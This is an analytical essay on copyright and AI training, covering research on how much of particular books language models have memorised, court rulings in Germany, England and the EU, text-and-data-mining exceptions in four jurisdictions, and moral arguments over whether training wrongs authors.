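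A finding that a model has memorised a text, in the scientific sense, does not establish that anyone can get the text out. For Llama 3.1 70B, a probability as low as 10⁻²⁷ of generating a 50-token passage from a particular book can be evidence that the model memorised the passage, because the model assigns even lower probabilities to passages from a similar book outside its training data. At that probability, nobody could obtain the passage by asking for it.

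### Which books have models memorised?

The 2025 tests found very large differences between books. One of them was *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, the first-named plaintiff in the case against Meta. The table gives the share of each book that lay within passages a model would reproduce at least once in 100 attempts:

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
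| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.3% |

All three models had trained on Books3, which contains both books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised effectively all of *1984*, even though it had memorised only about 0.6% of a random sample of Books3 passages, a figure that seems to support developers who call memorisation a rare bug.

The rates also depend on who trained the model. At the 0.1% threshold, Cooper and colleagues could extract about 49% of *The Alchemist* from Llama 3.1 70B, but only about 6% from Qwen 2.5 72B and 4% from DeepSeek V1 67B, two Chinese models of similar size. Developers can therefore influence how much a model memorises, for instance by removing duplicates from its training data.

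A low extraction rate can also reflect a weak test. The researchers could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token openings, but nearly 80% with 800-token openings. This matters for *Kadrey*, in which the experts extracted only short fragments of the plaintiffs' books. In the later tests, most of their books gave results similar to those for *Sandman Slim*, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised most of *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates, another plaintiff. Such differences make it hard for authors to bring a class action about memorisation, because evidence about one book proves little about another.

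The researchers obtained a whole book as well as short passages. Starting from six tokens of *Harry Potter*, Llama 3.1 70B generated a copy of all 304 pages that matched the original at 99.2%. The researchers' program supplied the chapter headings. Lemley and Cooper report that the same model produced hundreds of pages of *1984* from the novel's first sentence.

Commercial products add filters, but these do not always work. According to Lemley and Cooper, Ahmed and colleagues reported in January 2026 that they had extracted large portions of copyrighted books, nearly word for word, from four commercial systems, including versions of ChatGPT and Claude. These systems and Llama 3.1 are older than the leading models of late 2026, so the rates are not estimates for current products.

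### Two courts, one week apart

GEMA, which collects royalties for German composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. ChatGPT had reproduced large parts of them word for word in response to simple queries, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). On 11 November 2025 the Munich court largely ruled for GEMA. It ordered OpenAI to stop and to provide information, and held the company liable for damages.

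In *GEMA v OpenAI*, the Munich Regional Court held that memorising song lyrics in a model's weights and reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers each infringed copyright, and that Germany's exception for text and data mining covered neither (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*). The court accepted that developers cannot easily remove training data from a finished model, but still required them to prevent further infringement (Bird & Bird, *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*).

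A week earlier, in Getty Images v. Stability AI, the English High Court had rejected a claim that the image generator Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. By the end of the trial, Getty had dropped its claims about training and about copied pictures in the output. Its main copyright case then rested on the claim that Stability had brought an "infringing copy" into the United Kingdom in the form of the model. Getty argued that the model qualified because making it had involved copying the photographs, even if it kept none of them. Justice Joanna Smith disagreed, holding that a model that has never stored a copy is not an infringing copy. She found that the weights "do not directly store the pixel values" of the training images and that any single image had only a limited effect on them.

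The legal conflict between the Munich and Getty rulings is narrower than The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* suggests when it describes the Munich ruling as a sharply different path. The two courts were working from different facts. In Munich, the model reproduced lyrics almost word for word, and the judges inferred that it had retained them. Smith had no comparable reproduction of Getty's photographs before her, and found that the model stored none. A court could accept both rulings by holding that a model infringes if it retains a work but not if it only learned from it.

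Some conflict remains because an English court could adopt Smith's point about pixel values as a general rule and reject claims over memorised lyrics too, since weights do not directly store words either. That would be a mistake, because a compressed music file is a copy even though it does not directly store the sound wave. Researchers have also obtained images from Stable Diffusion that closely match particular training photographs, so Smith's finding should not be extended to every picture in its training data.

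Neither ruling is final. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025 (MME (2026)), and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court. It was still undecided at the end of July 2026, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026). It could go to the EU's Court of Justice, and the Munich judges pointed to a Hungarian case there that raises related questions, the European Audiovisual Observatory notes. In England, Smith gave Getty permission in December 2025 to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". Lemley and Cooper, who were still updating their article in August 2026, cite her judgment without mentioning any decision on appeal.

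On 31 July 2026 the Munich court ruled for GEMA again, this time against Suno, whose software generates music. According to Tageblatt's *Gericht stärkt Urheberrechte gegen KI-Musikfirma Suno* (2026), the case concerned six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young", and a central question was whether the model stores them. Suno denied copying the songs directly but admitted using "Forever Young" during development. Rath's *Klage der Gema* (2026) reports that Suno must pay damages, though *KI-Urteil* adds that the court has not finally settled any payment. This judgment is not final either.

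### When would weights be a copy in US law?

In 2023 Judge Chhabria dismissed a claim that Llama was an infringing adaptation of every book it had trained on, calling the theory "nonsensical". That ruling does not cover a book that someone can show the model has memorised. Lemley and Cooper expect courts to ask how easily someone can extract the work from the model. On that test, Llama 3.1 70B probably contains a copy of *Harry Potter*, because prompting it with a few words reliably produces the rest, but it contains no copy of *Sandman Slim*, because thousands of attempts produce nothing significant. Lemley has represented defendants in *Kadrey* and *Bartz*, although the conclusion about *Harry Potter* is unfavourable to Meta.

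The hard case is a work that a model reproduces only once in 1,000 attempts. Lemley and Cooper compare the model with Microsoft Word, which contains no novels but can produce any English novel if the user types it in. They reason that the 999 other answers are not stored in the model, so it seems odd to say that the thousandth is. They tentatively conclude that the model contains the ingredients for a copy but not the copy itself.

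They also describe a difficulty with this view. If the memorised passage has a probability of one in 1,000 and each alternative has one in 100 million, the passage clearly has a special place in the model. This fits the measurements better than the comparison with Word, which is no more likely to produce one novel than another. In many cases, software that searches for the most probable continuation can also recover a passage nearly word for word at the first attempt, even if the passage has a probability of only 0.1%.

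A test based on how easily a work can be extracted therefore gives results that change with the state of research. The weights Meta published in 2024 have not changed, but they could become a copy of another novel when someone publishes a better extraction method. New evidence often reveals an old infringement, but under this test ease of extraction is part of what makes the weights a copy, so a developer could not know its legal position when it released the model.

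Liability for what a model stores would have the greatest consequences for companies that publish their weights. Cooper and colleagues assume, conservatively, that people have downloaded Llama 3.1 70B a million times. If its weights contain *Harry Potter*, Meta may have distributed a million copies of the book. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 per infringed work without proof of loss, and a court can order the destruction of infringing copies. A company that keeps its model on its own servers makes far fewer copies, even if the model has memorised just as much.

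A company can filter the answers of a model it hosts but loses that control once people download the weights. This is at least one good policy reason for treating published models more harshly, though Lemley and Cooper see none. It justifies more care before release, but liability for a million separate infringements would be a crude way to encourage that care. Fair use might also excuse the copy in the weights, particularly if the model's answers contain none of the book. That defence is harder to make when the weights themselves are the product.

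### Memorisation and infringement are different things

Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) argue in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* that memorisation is neither necessary nor sufficient for infringement. It is not sufficient because a model may memorise something copyright does not protect, such as a phone number or an idiom. To show that it is not necessary, they present pictures a Google image generator made of Super Mario in new poses and styles. As far as they know, none of these pictures appeared in the training data. Copyright protects a sufficiently distinctive character as well as particular drawings of him, so the pictures may infringe even if the model did not reproduce any picture it trained on.

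Both points are sound, and they limit what the extraction rates can prove. A paraphrased story that keeps a novel's characters and plot may also infringe, but a test for matching words would miss it.

Haviv and colleagues go further and deny that extracting a work from a model shows that the model holds a copy. Someone has to choose the prompt, often with the original text at hand. They compare extraction to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan, which shows that the brain signals carry information about the picture but not that the brain contains a copy of it. They add that an encrypted file is arguably not a copy either if nobody has the key.

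Lemley and Cooper answer that a prompt affects whether memorised text becomes visible, but cannot put the text into the weights. They also reject the comparison with brain scans, because there a separate program fills in the picture, while a language model generates the text itself.

The better argument depends on how much of the text the user supplies. A researcher who must give a model 50 tokens to get the next 50 needs half the book to recover the other half. That is not a practical way to read a novel, and in such cases Haviv and colleagues are right to doubt that the model works like a stored file. But when a six-token prompt produced 304 pages of *Harry Potter*, nearly all of the text came from the weights, which seem to do everything a copy would need to do.

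### Should the law judge outputs alone?

Haviv and colleagues would assess copyright risk by what a model produces. Lemley and Cooper also prefer that rule and suggest amending the Copyright Act to cover only copies that reach people. They doubt that courts can adopt the rule under the present Act. Older cases support their doubt. In *Walker* and *Sega*, the courts treated copies as potentially infringing even though no customer saw them.

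The choice of rule changes who can sue. Before any defence, such as fair use, the results would be roughly these:

| Example | Rule based on the weights | Rule based on outputs | Rule based on training copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sandman Slim*, which Llama hardly memorised | No claim | No claim | Claim |
| *Harry Potter*, which Llama 3.1 70B memorised | Claim | Claim for each copy someone generates | Claim |
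| A new picture of Super Mario | Uncertain | Claim | Claim only over the pictures used in training |

A rule that bases liability on what a model produces fits the most familiar kind of harm. J. K. Rowling may lose a reader if a chatbot reproduces her book, but not merely because a model's parameters sit on a server. The rule also leaves researchers free to train a model on modern novels and publish only what they learn about language. It would treat published and hosted models alike, and judges would not have to decide what a model's billions of parameters contain.

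But Kadrey would get nothing under the rule, even though Meta took his book from a shadow library. Supporters can reply that the download is a separate wrong, as Alsup held in *Bartz*. That is a good answer, but it requires judging more than outputs. It also does nothing for authors whose books the developer bought.

The rule would also be hard for authors to enforce. If a million people each give a chatbot the opening of a passage, and it completes the passage word for word 0.1% of the time, about 1,000 of them will receive a copy in private conversations that the author cannot see. These users have little reason to report the copies and may not recognise the text. The author could test the chatbot herself, but she would need 1,000 attempts on average to get one copy, and she would still not know how many other people had received it.

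Developers are much better placed than authors to search a model for memorised works. Cooper and colleagues needed 394 days of processor time for just over 3,000 experiments, or about three hours each. At that rate, testing one model on all of Books3 would take a thousand processors about four weeks. Lemley and Cooper consider it infeasible to test every work in a training set. They are surely right about the whole web, but testing books that a company has deliberately collected looks more like an ordinary expense of building a large model. An output rule would therefore work better if it required developers to search for memorised works before release instead of leaving authors to find copies.

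### Can clean outputs make up for unlawful training?

Utsunomiya and colleagues argue that a developer remains liable for copying disputed works even if it later repairs the model. They assume the best possible repair, after which the model answers every prompt exactly as it would have if the developer had retrained it without those works.

They are right if fair use did not excuse that copying. But liability for past copying does not make the repaired model an infringing copy. Utsunomiya and colleagues say the repaired model would be one, because someone could still recover the works from its weights. This is a good argument against a filter, which blocks the answer and leaves the weights unchanged. It fits poorly with their own best case, a model that behaves exactly as if it had never trained on a book, because no one can get the book out of that model by prompting it. Developers may never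 manage such a repair. Lemley and Cooper consider it very difficult, perhaps impossible, to remove a work's influence from a trained model completely.

The most persuasive part of the argument against a retroactive cure is financial. A developer that trains on unlicensed books saves the cost of licences and may reach the market sooner, and it keeps both advantages after deleting the files. If deletion is the worst penalty, copying first may be cheaper than buying licences. Utsunomiya and colleagues point to trade secret law, under which a court can stop a company from exploiting an improper head start. They also cite the Federal Trade Commission's 2021 case against the photo app company Everalbum, which had to give up algorithms as well as data.

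Taking away an unlawful gain requires some estimate of its size. One novel among seven million may have improved a model by an amount too small to measure, and a developer forced to destroy the model would lose far more than it gained from the novel. Utsunomiya and colleagues suggest a less drastic remedy, in which the developer saves versions of the model during training, returns to the last one saved before the disputed work was used, and trains again from there. This works only if the developer has recorded when it used each source, and it could still mean repeating months of training.

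A model can be unlawful even if its training was lawful. The fair use argument for training copies depends on those copies staying inside the company and serving only to train the model. If Meta had bought and scanned every copy of *Harry Potter* in its training data, it would have had a better defense against the charge of piracy, but the weights it published could still have contained the book.

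## How do laws written for automated analysis draw the line?

US judges have decided AI training cases under fair use, a general defence that predates computers. Elsewhere, legislators have written specific exceptions for automated analysis. Japan first did so in 2009, the UK in 2014, the EU in 2019 and Singapore in 2021. All of these laws came before ChatGPT, and most of their drafters were thinking of researchers who use software to find patterns in text. Whether the exceptions also cover copying to train a model that writes text depends largely on their wording.

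### The EU: mining is free unless the owner objects

The EU's 2019 copyright directive makes automation part of the legal test by defining text and data mining as "any automated analytical technique" for extracting information, such as patterns and correlations, from digital text and data. Under this definition, a sociologist who uses software to analyse how digital copies of a thousand newspaper articles describe migrants is mining, but she is not if she photocopies the articles and reads them herself, however systematically she does it.

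The directive contains two exceptions, described in Kochetkov's *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026). Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as universities and libraries, copy works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them. Copyright owners cannot opt out, and contracts cannot override the exception. Its scope is uncertain, partly because EU legislation offers little formal definition of scientific research, as Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Mission without definition no more?* points out.

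Article 4 covers everyone else, including companies that mine for profit. They also need lawful access and may keep their copies only as long as the mining requires. The owner can exclude a work by reserving the rights to it "in an appropriate manner", for example in machine-readable form if the work is online.

Lawyers disagree about whether training a text generator counts as mining. Tim Dornis, a law professor, and Sebastian Stober, a computer scientist, argued in a 2024 study that it does not, because the software takes in how authors put words together as well as the information they convey. But the definition of mining is broad enough to cover both, since it includes finding patterns, and word order has patterns. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also requires developers of general-purpose models to respect reservations under Article 4, which would make little sense if Article 4 did not cover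 training.

### A photograph that software checked

The leading German case on the mining exceptions, Kneschke v. LAION, concerned a dataset used for training. LAION, a non-profit association in Hamburg, published a free list of about 5.85 billion links to pictures, each with a description. To build it, LAION's software downloaded each picture, compared it with its description, and kept the link if the two matched. In 2021 LAION downloaded a photograph by Robert Kneschke from a stock photo agency's website, although the agency's terms of use prohibited scraping by bots.

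The Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION in September 2024 under the German version of the research exception. It held that comparing a picture with its description was mining, and that building the dataset was research because other people could use it to gain knowledge. The exception still applied even though companies also used the dataset, because LAION gave it away and Kneschke, the plaintiff, had not shown that any company controlled LAION.

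The judges did not need to apply the general exception, but they suggested that the agency's terms might have been a valid reservation even though written in ordinary English. They thought it would be inconsistent to let developers build software that understands language and then excuse them from using it to read a notice.

In December 2025 the Hanseatic Higher Regional Court, also in Hamburg, dismissed Kneschke's appeal. It held that the general exception also protected LAION, because Kneschke had not shown that software in 2021 could reliably recognise a reservation in ordinary prose and act on it. On that reasoning, a reservation that was ineffective in 2021 because of how it was worded might be effective today. The court allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

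Neither Hamburg court decided whether the exceptions cover training itself. LAION's software only checked whether pictures matched their captions, which is much closer to what a spam filter does than to what Claude does.

### Dolphins in Lake Balaton

The first generative AI case to reach the EU's Court of Justice began with a story on Like Company's free Hungarian news site about Lake Balaton. In July 2023, the site reported that a singer called Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at the lake. When someone later asked Google's Gemini chatbot for a summary, it mentioned a 25-metre pool and critics who feared for the dolphins. Neither detail was in the article, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*.

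The press publisher Like Company sued Google in Budapest over Gemini's answers and over the alleged use of its articles for training. It relied on a separate EU right that protects press publishers against online use of their publications, and did not claim copyright in the articles. The Hungarian court referred four questions to the Court of Justice. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who proposes a solution before the judges decide, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026.

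Szpunar advised the Court not to answer the two questions about training. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he reasoned that nothing showed Google had trained Gemini on these articles, and that training is not an online use of a press publication. For completeness, he added that the general mining exception usually permits training. In the *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he warns that some of his views on hypothetical points are provisional.

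Szpunar also set two limits, which Cornelißen (2026) describes in *EuGH-Gutachten*. Developers may not collect works from obviously illegal sources, such as shadow libraries, or bypass technical protection. They must also respect reservations of rights, including those in robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a website bots should not visit. He thinks that even terms of use may be enough to reserve rights if current crawlers can reliably interpret them.

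EU exceptions must also pass a three-step test. They may apply only in special cases, and may not conflict with a work's normal exploitation or unreasonably prejudice its owner. Szpunar concluded that training passes the test. Schrepel (2026) reports in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* that Szpunar reached this conclusion while accepting that a market for training licences already exists and that free training would reduce its revenue. Szpunar also wrote that copyright does not protect anyone against competition as such, which puts him closer to Judge Alsup than to Judge Chhabria.

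Szpunar thought a chatbot that retrieves an article to answer a question is allowed to repeat the facts in it. It could infringe the publisher's right if it gets round a paywall or similar barrier, or if its answer copies the article's expression so closely that the user no longer needs the original. Gemini's dolphin answer probably does not copy that closely, because Gemini invented much of it. Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns* (2026) emphasises the risk to chatbots, but the opinion favours developers on training.

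The judges may still be concerned about memorisation. Eunseo Hong of Courthouse News reports that at the hearing Judge Spineanu-Matei asked Google whether it acknowledged the risk. Google's lawyer answered that no one could rule it out with a statistical system, but that nothing showed the model had reproduced these articles. The Munich court in *GEMA* held that the mining exception did not cover memorised lyrics, and a judgment allowing training in general could leave that ruling in place. The Court of Justice is not bound by Szpunar's opinion and has not yet ruled.

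### Japan: copying that nobody is meant to enjoy

Japan's 2009 exception permitted copying for analysis by computer. In 2018 legislators replaced it with Article 30-4, which covers analysis with or without a computer and makes purpose the main test. Anyone may use a work to the extent necessary, as long as the aim is not to enjoy the ideas or feelings it conveys or to let somebody else enjoy them.

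Under Japan's law, a linguist who copies a thousand articles and classifies their verbs by hand can rely on the same rule as a company training a model, because neither copies the articles so that someone can read them for what they say. This is close to Matthew Sag's theory of non-expressive use, although Japan's rule also covers analysis done by people.

Japan's permission for data analysis does not cover uses that would "unreasonably prejudice the interests of the copyright owner". In guidance published in 2024, Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs gives the example of a database that its owner sells for data analysis. A company that copies the database for analysis without paying takes the product the owner is selling. Competition from works that share only the original's style does not normally count as such harm.

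Under the guidance, a user loses the exception even if enjoyment is only one of its purposes. A developer that trains a model on one illustrator's pictures so that it will reproduce recognisable parts of them has such a purpose. A developer that wants the model to imitate only her general style may not have one, but the line is difficult to draw because the developer may not know in advance which the model will do.

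Article 30-4 does not expressly require lawful access. The Agency strongly discourages knowingly collecting works from pirate sites, but does not treat this as automatically ruling out the exception. Japan is more lenient on this point than Alsup was with Anthropic, or than the EU would be under Szpunar's reading.

### Singapore: an exception that contracts cannot remove

Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 comes closest to naming AI training. Its definition of "computational data analysis" includes using a work as an example of a type of data "to improve the functioning of a computer program" in relation to that type of data. The Act's illustration is using images to train a program to recognise images. The wording seems to cover training a text generator on news articles too, since they are examples of prose, though the illustration concerns recognition rather than writing.

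Section 244 lets anyone, including a business, copy a work for this purpose. The user needs lawful access, and under the Act, someone who bypasses a paywall does not have it. The user also may not knowingly rely on an infringing copy, subject to a narrow exception. The user may not use the new copies for anything else, and may share them only to verify results or for joint research.

Section 187 voids a contract term to the extent that it excludes or restricts this permission. A newspaper can charge a developer for a subscription but cannot forbid it to analyse the content. To charge for the value of training, the newspaper would have to raise its subscription fee, which is awkward if most of its subscribers only want to read the news.

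### The UK: research only, for now

In the UK, section 29A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 permits copying for "a computational analysis of anything recorded in the work". The analysis must be solely for non-commercial research, and the researcher must have lawful access to the work. As in Singapore, a contract cannot take this permission away. A university can rely on section 29A to study the language of news reports, but a company training a product for sale cannot.

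The government proposed to change this with a general mining exception and an opt-out, much like the EU's. Kochetkov (2025) reports in *Who Owns the Knowledge?* that the consultation on the proposal drew more than 11,500 responses, with 88% favouring compulsory licences and only 3% favouring the government's plan. People with a strong interest in the outcome are the most likely to respond to a consultation, so these figures are weaker evidence of a public mandate than Kochetkov suggests, but the lack of support was hard for ministers to ignore.

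The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 required ministers to assess the options and report to Parliament by 18 March 2026. In that report, the government said it no longer preferred an exception with an opt-out, but it did not choose a replacement, so section 29A remained the law.

### The four regimes compared

| | Trigger | Commercial use | Access condition | Opt-out | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
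| EU, research | Automated analysis for scientific research | Only by bodies that qualify as research or heritage institutions | Lawful access | No | Judged separately |
| EU, general | Automated analysis for any purpose | Yes | Lawful access | Yes | Judged separately |
| Japan | No purpose of enjoying the work, whether a person or a machine analyses it | Yes | None stated | No, but a limit for unreasonable harm | Judged separately, though an intention to reproduce expression can make the training unlawful |
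| Singapore | Analysis by computer program | Yes | Lawful access | No | Judged separately |
| UK | Computational analysis for research | No | Lawful access | No | Judged separately |

None of these laws sets a maximum number of works. The Japanese definition of analysis refers to large quantities of works or data, so copying on a large scale helps a user meet it. Whether the use is commercial is decisive in the UK but matters little in Japan or Singapore.

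### One text generator in four places

Suppose a company copies two million news articles from websites that anyone can read for free, trains a text generator on them and sells access to it. The publishers of 300,000 of the articles have used robots.txt to refuse training. Suppose also that all the copying happens in one country, since each country's exception covers only copying governed by its own law.

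In the EU, the company could probably train on 1.7 million articles under Article 4, if the Court of Justice follows Szpunar. It would have to license the other 300,000 or leave them out.

In Japan, it could probably use all two million. But the Agency's guidance suggests that getting round a technical block may cause unreasonable harm if the publisher is likely to sell the same articles as a database for analysis, so some of the 300,000 may be off limits.

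Singapore's law would probably also allow all two million. The publishers could argue that a bot which ignores robots.txt lacks lawful access. The company would answer that the pages are open to everyone and that the Act does not let a publisher use a contract to forbid analysis. The Act's illustrations deal with paywalls and breaches of a database's terms of use, so they do not settle the point.

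In the UK, the company could not rely on section 29A for any of the articles, because it is training a commercial product. It would need a licence or another exception, or it could train abroad, as Stability AI said it had done with Stable Diffusion. If it trained abroad, it might still have to meet the AI Act's separate requirements to sell its model in the EU.

The laws agree more about what the company may sell than about what it may copy. None of the mining exceptions covers an answer in which the generator reproduces most of an article. If the answer reports the same facts in new words, copyright law generally doesn't prohibit it in any of the four places, even if readers stop visiting the newspaper's website.

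### Is it defensible to favour the machine?

Librarians and researchers who campaigned for the European exceptions used the slogan "the right to read is the right to mine". On this view, a mining exception only removes an obstacle and gives machines no privilege. A sociologist may already read a thousand articles without permission, and the exception lets her use software to do the same.

The purpose of the copying also supports different treatment, for the same reason that Google's book scanning fared better in court than Texaco's photocopying. Licensing is a practical problem too. According to Schrepel, Szpunar accepts that individual licences would carry considerable transaction costs.

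In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief funded by Meta, Biga (2026) says that authors keep their rights over what a finished model produces. He considers the EU's opt-out a workable compromise if rights holders have clear, standard ways to reserve their rights. He warns that countries with strict rules may lose the chance to develop models that understand their own languages and cultures, but concedes that easier access to data reduces the direct benefits to its owners.

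The slogan is most persuasive when mining produces the kind of knowledge a reader could have gained, and less persuasive for what Benjamin Sobel calls market-encroaching uses, such as a machine that writes news. Legislators could justify an exception for analysis because it did not affect the market for reading, but in these cases the exception covers a product that may take readers away.

EU law lets member states allow people to copy works at home for private, non-commercial use, but only if the copyright owners receive fair compensation, often from a levy on devices such as phones and memory cards. Article 4, the exception for text and data mining, provides for no compensation, even when a company copies millions of works to build a commercial product. The home user enjoys the copy and the software does not, but that difference does not explain why a person who copies one album should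 contribute to a fund for musicians while a company training a music generator pays nothing.

The opt-out is meant to answer this objection by letting an owner who wants payment refuse and then negotiate, but it works only if refusal is practical. Kneschke's photograph was on an agency's website, so he depended on the agency's notice. An author whose book is quoted at length on other people's sites would depend on those sites' notices. A reservation made today also doesn't affect copies that a developer lawfully used and finished with years ago.

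Schrepel identifies a further problem for news publishers. If they block Google's bots, they may vanish from its search results, while Google can usually find another article on the same subject. Szpunar notes that Google uses the same bots for its chatbot and its search engine, yet he assumes that publishers are in a strong bargaining position because they can block chatbots. This is a strong objection to relying on blocks against live retrieval, but a weaker one for training, because Google offers publishers a separate control, Google-Extended, which does not affect their place in search. Cornelißen reports that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft also plan to honour a common robots.txt signal against training.

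Favouring machine analysis is therefore easy to defend for LAION's caption check but harder for a commercial text generator. Legislators could restrict the exception to analysis that does not produce competing works, but a model that translates medical records may also write news, and its developer may not know during training how customers will use it. They could instead permit the training and charge for the resulting competition. Martin Senftleben, a copyright scholar based in the Netherlands, has proposed a levy on generative AI systems that would go to collecting societies' social and cultural funds. The levy would avoid having to work out how much each article contributed to a model, but an author whose work was especially useful might receive no more than one whose work the developer never copied.

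## Is there a moral difference between a person learning and a machine being trained?

A legislature can permit something that wrongs authors, or forbid something that wrongs nobody, so the statutes on automated analysis do not settle whether training is fair to the people whose work it uses. Defenders of training often rely on a moral argument from parity:

1. A person with lawful access to a book may learn from it and write something new without asking its author.
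2. Training a model on the book is the same act, carried out by a machine.
3. If a person may do something, she may have a machine do it for her.
4. So a developer with lawful access to a book does its author no wrong by training a model on it.

The blogger giovanh argues that anyone who can view a work may learn from it, and that training is a kind of viewing and analysis. Perault (2026) defends a similar freedom in *Preserving the Freedom to Learn in AI*, published on the website of a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. Both arguments assume lawful access, so neither excuses taking books from a shadow library.

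### Is it the same act?

Few people would give up the first step, that people may learn from others' work without a licence. giovanh argues that if artists needed a licence for every influence, only large companies could afford to make art. But the step may be true only of people as they are now. González Salmerón (2025) suggests in *Can Copyright Survive AI?* that we might need to rethink how copyright treats people too if anyone could read a thousand books and write a hundred bestsellers in a single day.

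The second step depends on how one describes the act. "Finding patterns in old works and using them to make new ones" covers both a novelist and a language model. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) states that "humans read; AI systems copy." That is true, but the copy does not seem to be what authors mind most. If a developer pointed a camera at each page of Bartz's *The Lost Night*, adjusted its model's weights and kept no image, a novelist who objects to training would hardly be satisfied. A reader with a perfect memory would retain the whole text, but would not wrong Bartz by reading it.

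A more important difference is that nobody learns anything when a developer trains a model. A student who reads *The Lost Night* may learn how to build suspense. After a training run, no one at Anthropic knows more about suspense, but the company has a better product to sell. So the developer is not doing what the student does, even if the software's calculations resemble learning.

People's freedom to learn rests partly on their freedom of thought. *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training* (Bozenhard, 2026) summarises a 2026 article in which the philosopher James McIntyre develops this point. He argues that if creators had broad rights over the use of their work, more like patents than copyrights, a reader's freedom of thought would usually outweigh those rights. A model has no such freedom, so the rights would still apply to training. McIntyre ultimately doubts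 that creators have such broad rights. Without them, the argument shows only that a developer cannot use a reader's freedom of thought to justify training.

The third step is true of washing dishes but not of everything. A village may let anyone pick mushrooms in its wood and still object when a company sends machines to pick them all. The villagers never needed to limit what one person with a basket could take, which fits Surden's account of cost as a form of protection. Using a book, unlike picking a mushroom, leaves it there for everyone else, so a critic of training has to identify a harm other than depletion.

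The parity argument therefore fails as a general proof. Training may still be morally acceptable for other reasons, and anyone who thinks it wrongs authors has to explain how.

### Whose labour is in the model?

In *AI Art is Theft* (2024), the philosopher Trystan Goetze distinguishes several kinds of theft that artists could mean when they complain that image generators steal from them. Goetze argues that the developers have not carried out a heist, because the artists still have their pictures. Plagiarism is not the main problem either, because the generators seldom reproduce a training picture, and a user who passes off a generated picture as her own is deceiving people rather than stealing.

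Goetze concludes that the central charge is theft of labour. Goetze quotes an artist who compares AI developers to people who build robots to harvest a farmer's wheat without consent and give it to bakers. The artist complains that AI's defenders then ask why anyone is angry, since bread is bread.

Goetze supports the charge with John Locke's theory of property. Locke argued that people own themselves and therefore their labour, so when they mix their labour with something unowned, they own the result. An artist's unowned materials include language, ideas, techniques and works in the public domain. On this account, Bartz owns her novel because she made it from such materials, and a developer has no more right to build a model from it than a baker has to use stolen wheat.

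But Bartz can still sell her novel after it is copied, whereas a farmer whose wheat is stolen has none left to sell. Locke's idea of mixing labour is also unclear. Robert Nozick asked whether someone who pours her tomato juice into the sea comes to own the sea or has lost her juice. Goetze sets that objection aside, but it is awkward here because Bartz's contribution to a model is mixed with those of millions of other writers.

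*The AI Copyright Trap* (2025) describes another mistake, the "if value, then (property) right" fallacy. A café next to a theatre makes money from the audience but owes the actors nothing. Yet the café would be a free-rider under the Lockean view described in *Between Copyright and Computer Science* (2024), which treats every uncompensated benefit as free-riding.

Copyhype, a blog that supports copyright owners, replies that nobody expects engineers, chip manufacturers or power companies to supply AI developers for nothing, so authors should be able to negotiate too. The comparison makes free training look unfair, but a chip manufacturer can refuse to sell because it owns the chips. The dispute is about whether an author may refuse to let a developer learn from a book it has already bought, so the comparison assumes part of what it needs to prove.

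Goetze recognises that the most serious difficulty for the labour argument is that artists constantly use one another's work. If using someone's creative labour without permission is theft, then most art is theft, and if it is not, training is not theft either. To avoid this dilemma, Goetze argues that training breaks the norms under which artists share their work, distributes opportunities unjustly and repeats a colonial pattern of extraction. The labour argument therefore needs these other arguments to distinguish a developer from an art student.

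Exploitation is a more promising charge than theft, because a person can be treated unfairly without losing any property. The charge would be that a developer keeps nearly all the gains from a product that depends on other people's work, while no single author has the power to bargain for a share. But a fair share is hard to determine. If Anthropic had divided $100 million equally among the seven million books it pirated, the payment would have been about $14 per book. An author could reasonably call the arrangement unfair even though her own share would be small.

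Locke also held that people who take from what is common to all must leave "enough, and as good" for others. Goetze accepts that ideas do not run out, but argues that image generators break the spirit of the rule by "suffocating the competition" at a speed and scale no artist can match. That stretches Locke's rule a long way, because the rule protects access to materials. An illustrator who loses customers to image generators never owned those customers, and she can still use every idea and technique she had before.

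Goetze has a better argument from John Rawls, who held that inequalities are just only if they benefit the people who are worst off. Image generators seem to do the reverse by taking income from poorly paid artists and enriching large technology companies. But Rawls was concerned with the worst off in a whole society, not in one occupation. Some of the worst off may gain from cheap pictures, translations or legal explanations that they could never have paid a professional for. Whether those gains outweigh the artists' losses depends on incomes, prices and how a government taxes and spends the new wealth.

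### What did authors agree to?

Goetze's argument about norms draws on theories of privacy, including Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. Nissenbaum holds that people share information in a particular setting, with expectations about who will receive it and on what terms, rather than simply making it public or keeping it private. For example, a patient tells her doctor about an illness so that the doctor can treat it. If the doctor tells her employer, he breaks the norms of that setting, even if he never promised secrecy.

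A novelist who publishes a book expects strangers to read it and some of them to learn from it, but she also expects them not to reprint it. According to Goetze, artists have long accepted others drawing inspiration from their work, but they never accepted developers gathering billions of pictures to build image generators. A developer therefore needs explicit consent that an art student does not need.

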